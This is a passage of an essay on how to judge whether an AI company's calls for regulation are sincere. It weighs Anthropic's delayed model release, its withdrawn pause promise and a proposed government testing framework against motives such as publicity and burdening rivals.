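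To borrow a skeptic's credibility, advocates would need the skeptic to sign a statement about what should happen. Fewer people would have signed a statement such as "No company should release a model that fails a government hacking test", but each signature would have meant more.

### When a company asks for limits

AI companies look like ideal endorsers of regulation, since they usually resist it and know more about their models than anyone in Congress. But people disagree about whether Anthropic would rather be left alone or expects to profit from regulation. Its calls for regulation deserve attention if they go against its interests, but they are predictable if it expects to profit.

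In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, took the second view and accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company depends on startups as customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The reply is persuasive about startups, because a company trying to crush small competitors wouldn't support a law that leaves them alone. It is less persuasive about larger rivals. A rule can apply equally to every big developer and still be hardest on those that, unlike Anthropic, let anyone download their models, since they can't withdraw a model once it is out.

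The same act can fit several motives, so it helps to ask what a company would do under each.

| Act | If the company is sincerely worried | If it wants publicity | If it wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that AI is dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supports rules that exempt small developers | Probably | Probably | Only if its main rivals are large |
| Delays selling a powerful model | Yes | If the publicity is worth more than the sales | Unlikely |
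| Accepts tests that could block its own next model | Yes | Unlikely | If it expects to pass more easily than they would |

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Delaying sales looks like a costly signal, but the cost is hard to judge, because news that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for the next one. Anthropic put Fable on general sale in June. Suppose a delay loses a company $5 million in sales. If the attention it attracts is worth $2 million, only a company that is really worried would accept the loss. If the attention is worth $6 million, a company that wasn't worried at all would do the same.

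Better evidence came from outside the company. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anyone who accepts that finding can ignore Anthropic's motives. Trahan also attributed her support for a federal bill to what the model could do.

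In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause under certain conditions whatever its competitors did. By then, keeping the promise would have required a larger sacrifice. The withdrawal is strong evidence against relying on the company's voluntary promises, but weaker evidence that its warnings are false. Suppose a company worried about AI risk values a pause by every developer at 10, a pause by itself alone at −5, and a continued race at 0. It would abandon a promise to pause alone and still campaign for a law that made everyone pause. But a company that cared only about profit would also abandon the promise, and might campaign for the law if it expected the law to fail.

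The details of what a company asks for can help distinguish these cases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a framework of the kind that companies propose. The framework's main provision is a compulsory evaluation of new models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. But the evaluators can't block a release, and if they miss a deadline, the developer may go ahead. A company could endorse those rules without believing that any of its models would ever be dangerous, because a bad result wouldn't stop a sale. If it asked Congress to let the evaluators block releases and to give them enough staff to finish on time, it would risk having its own next product blocked.
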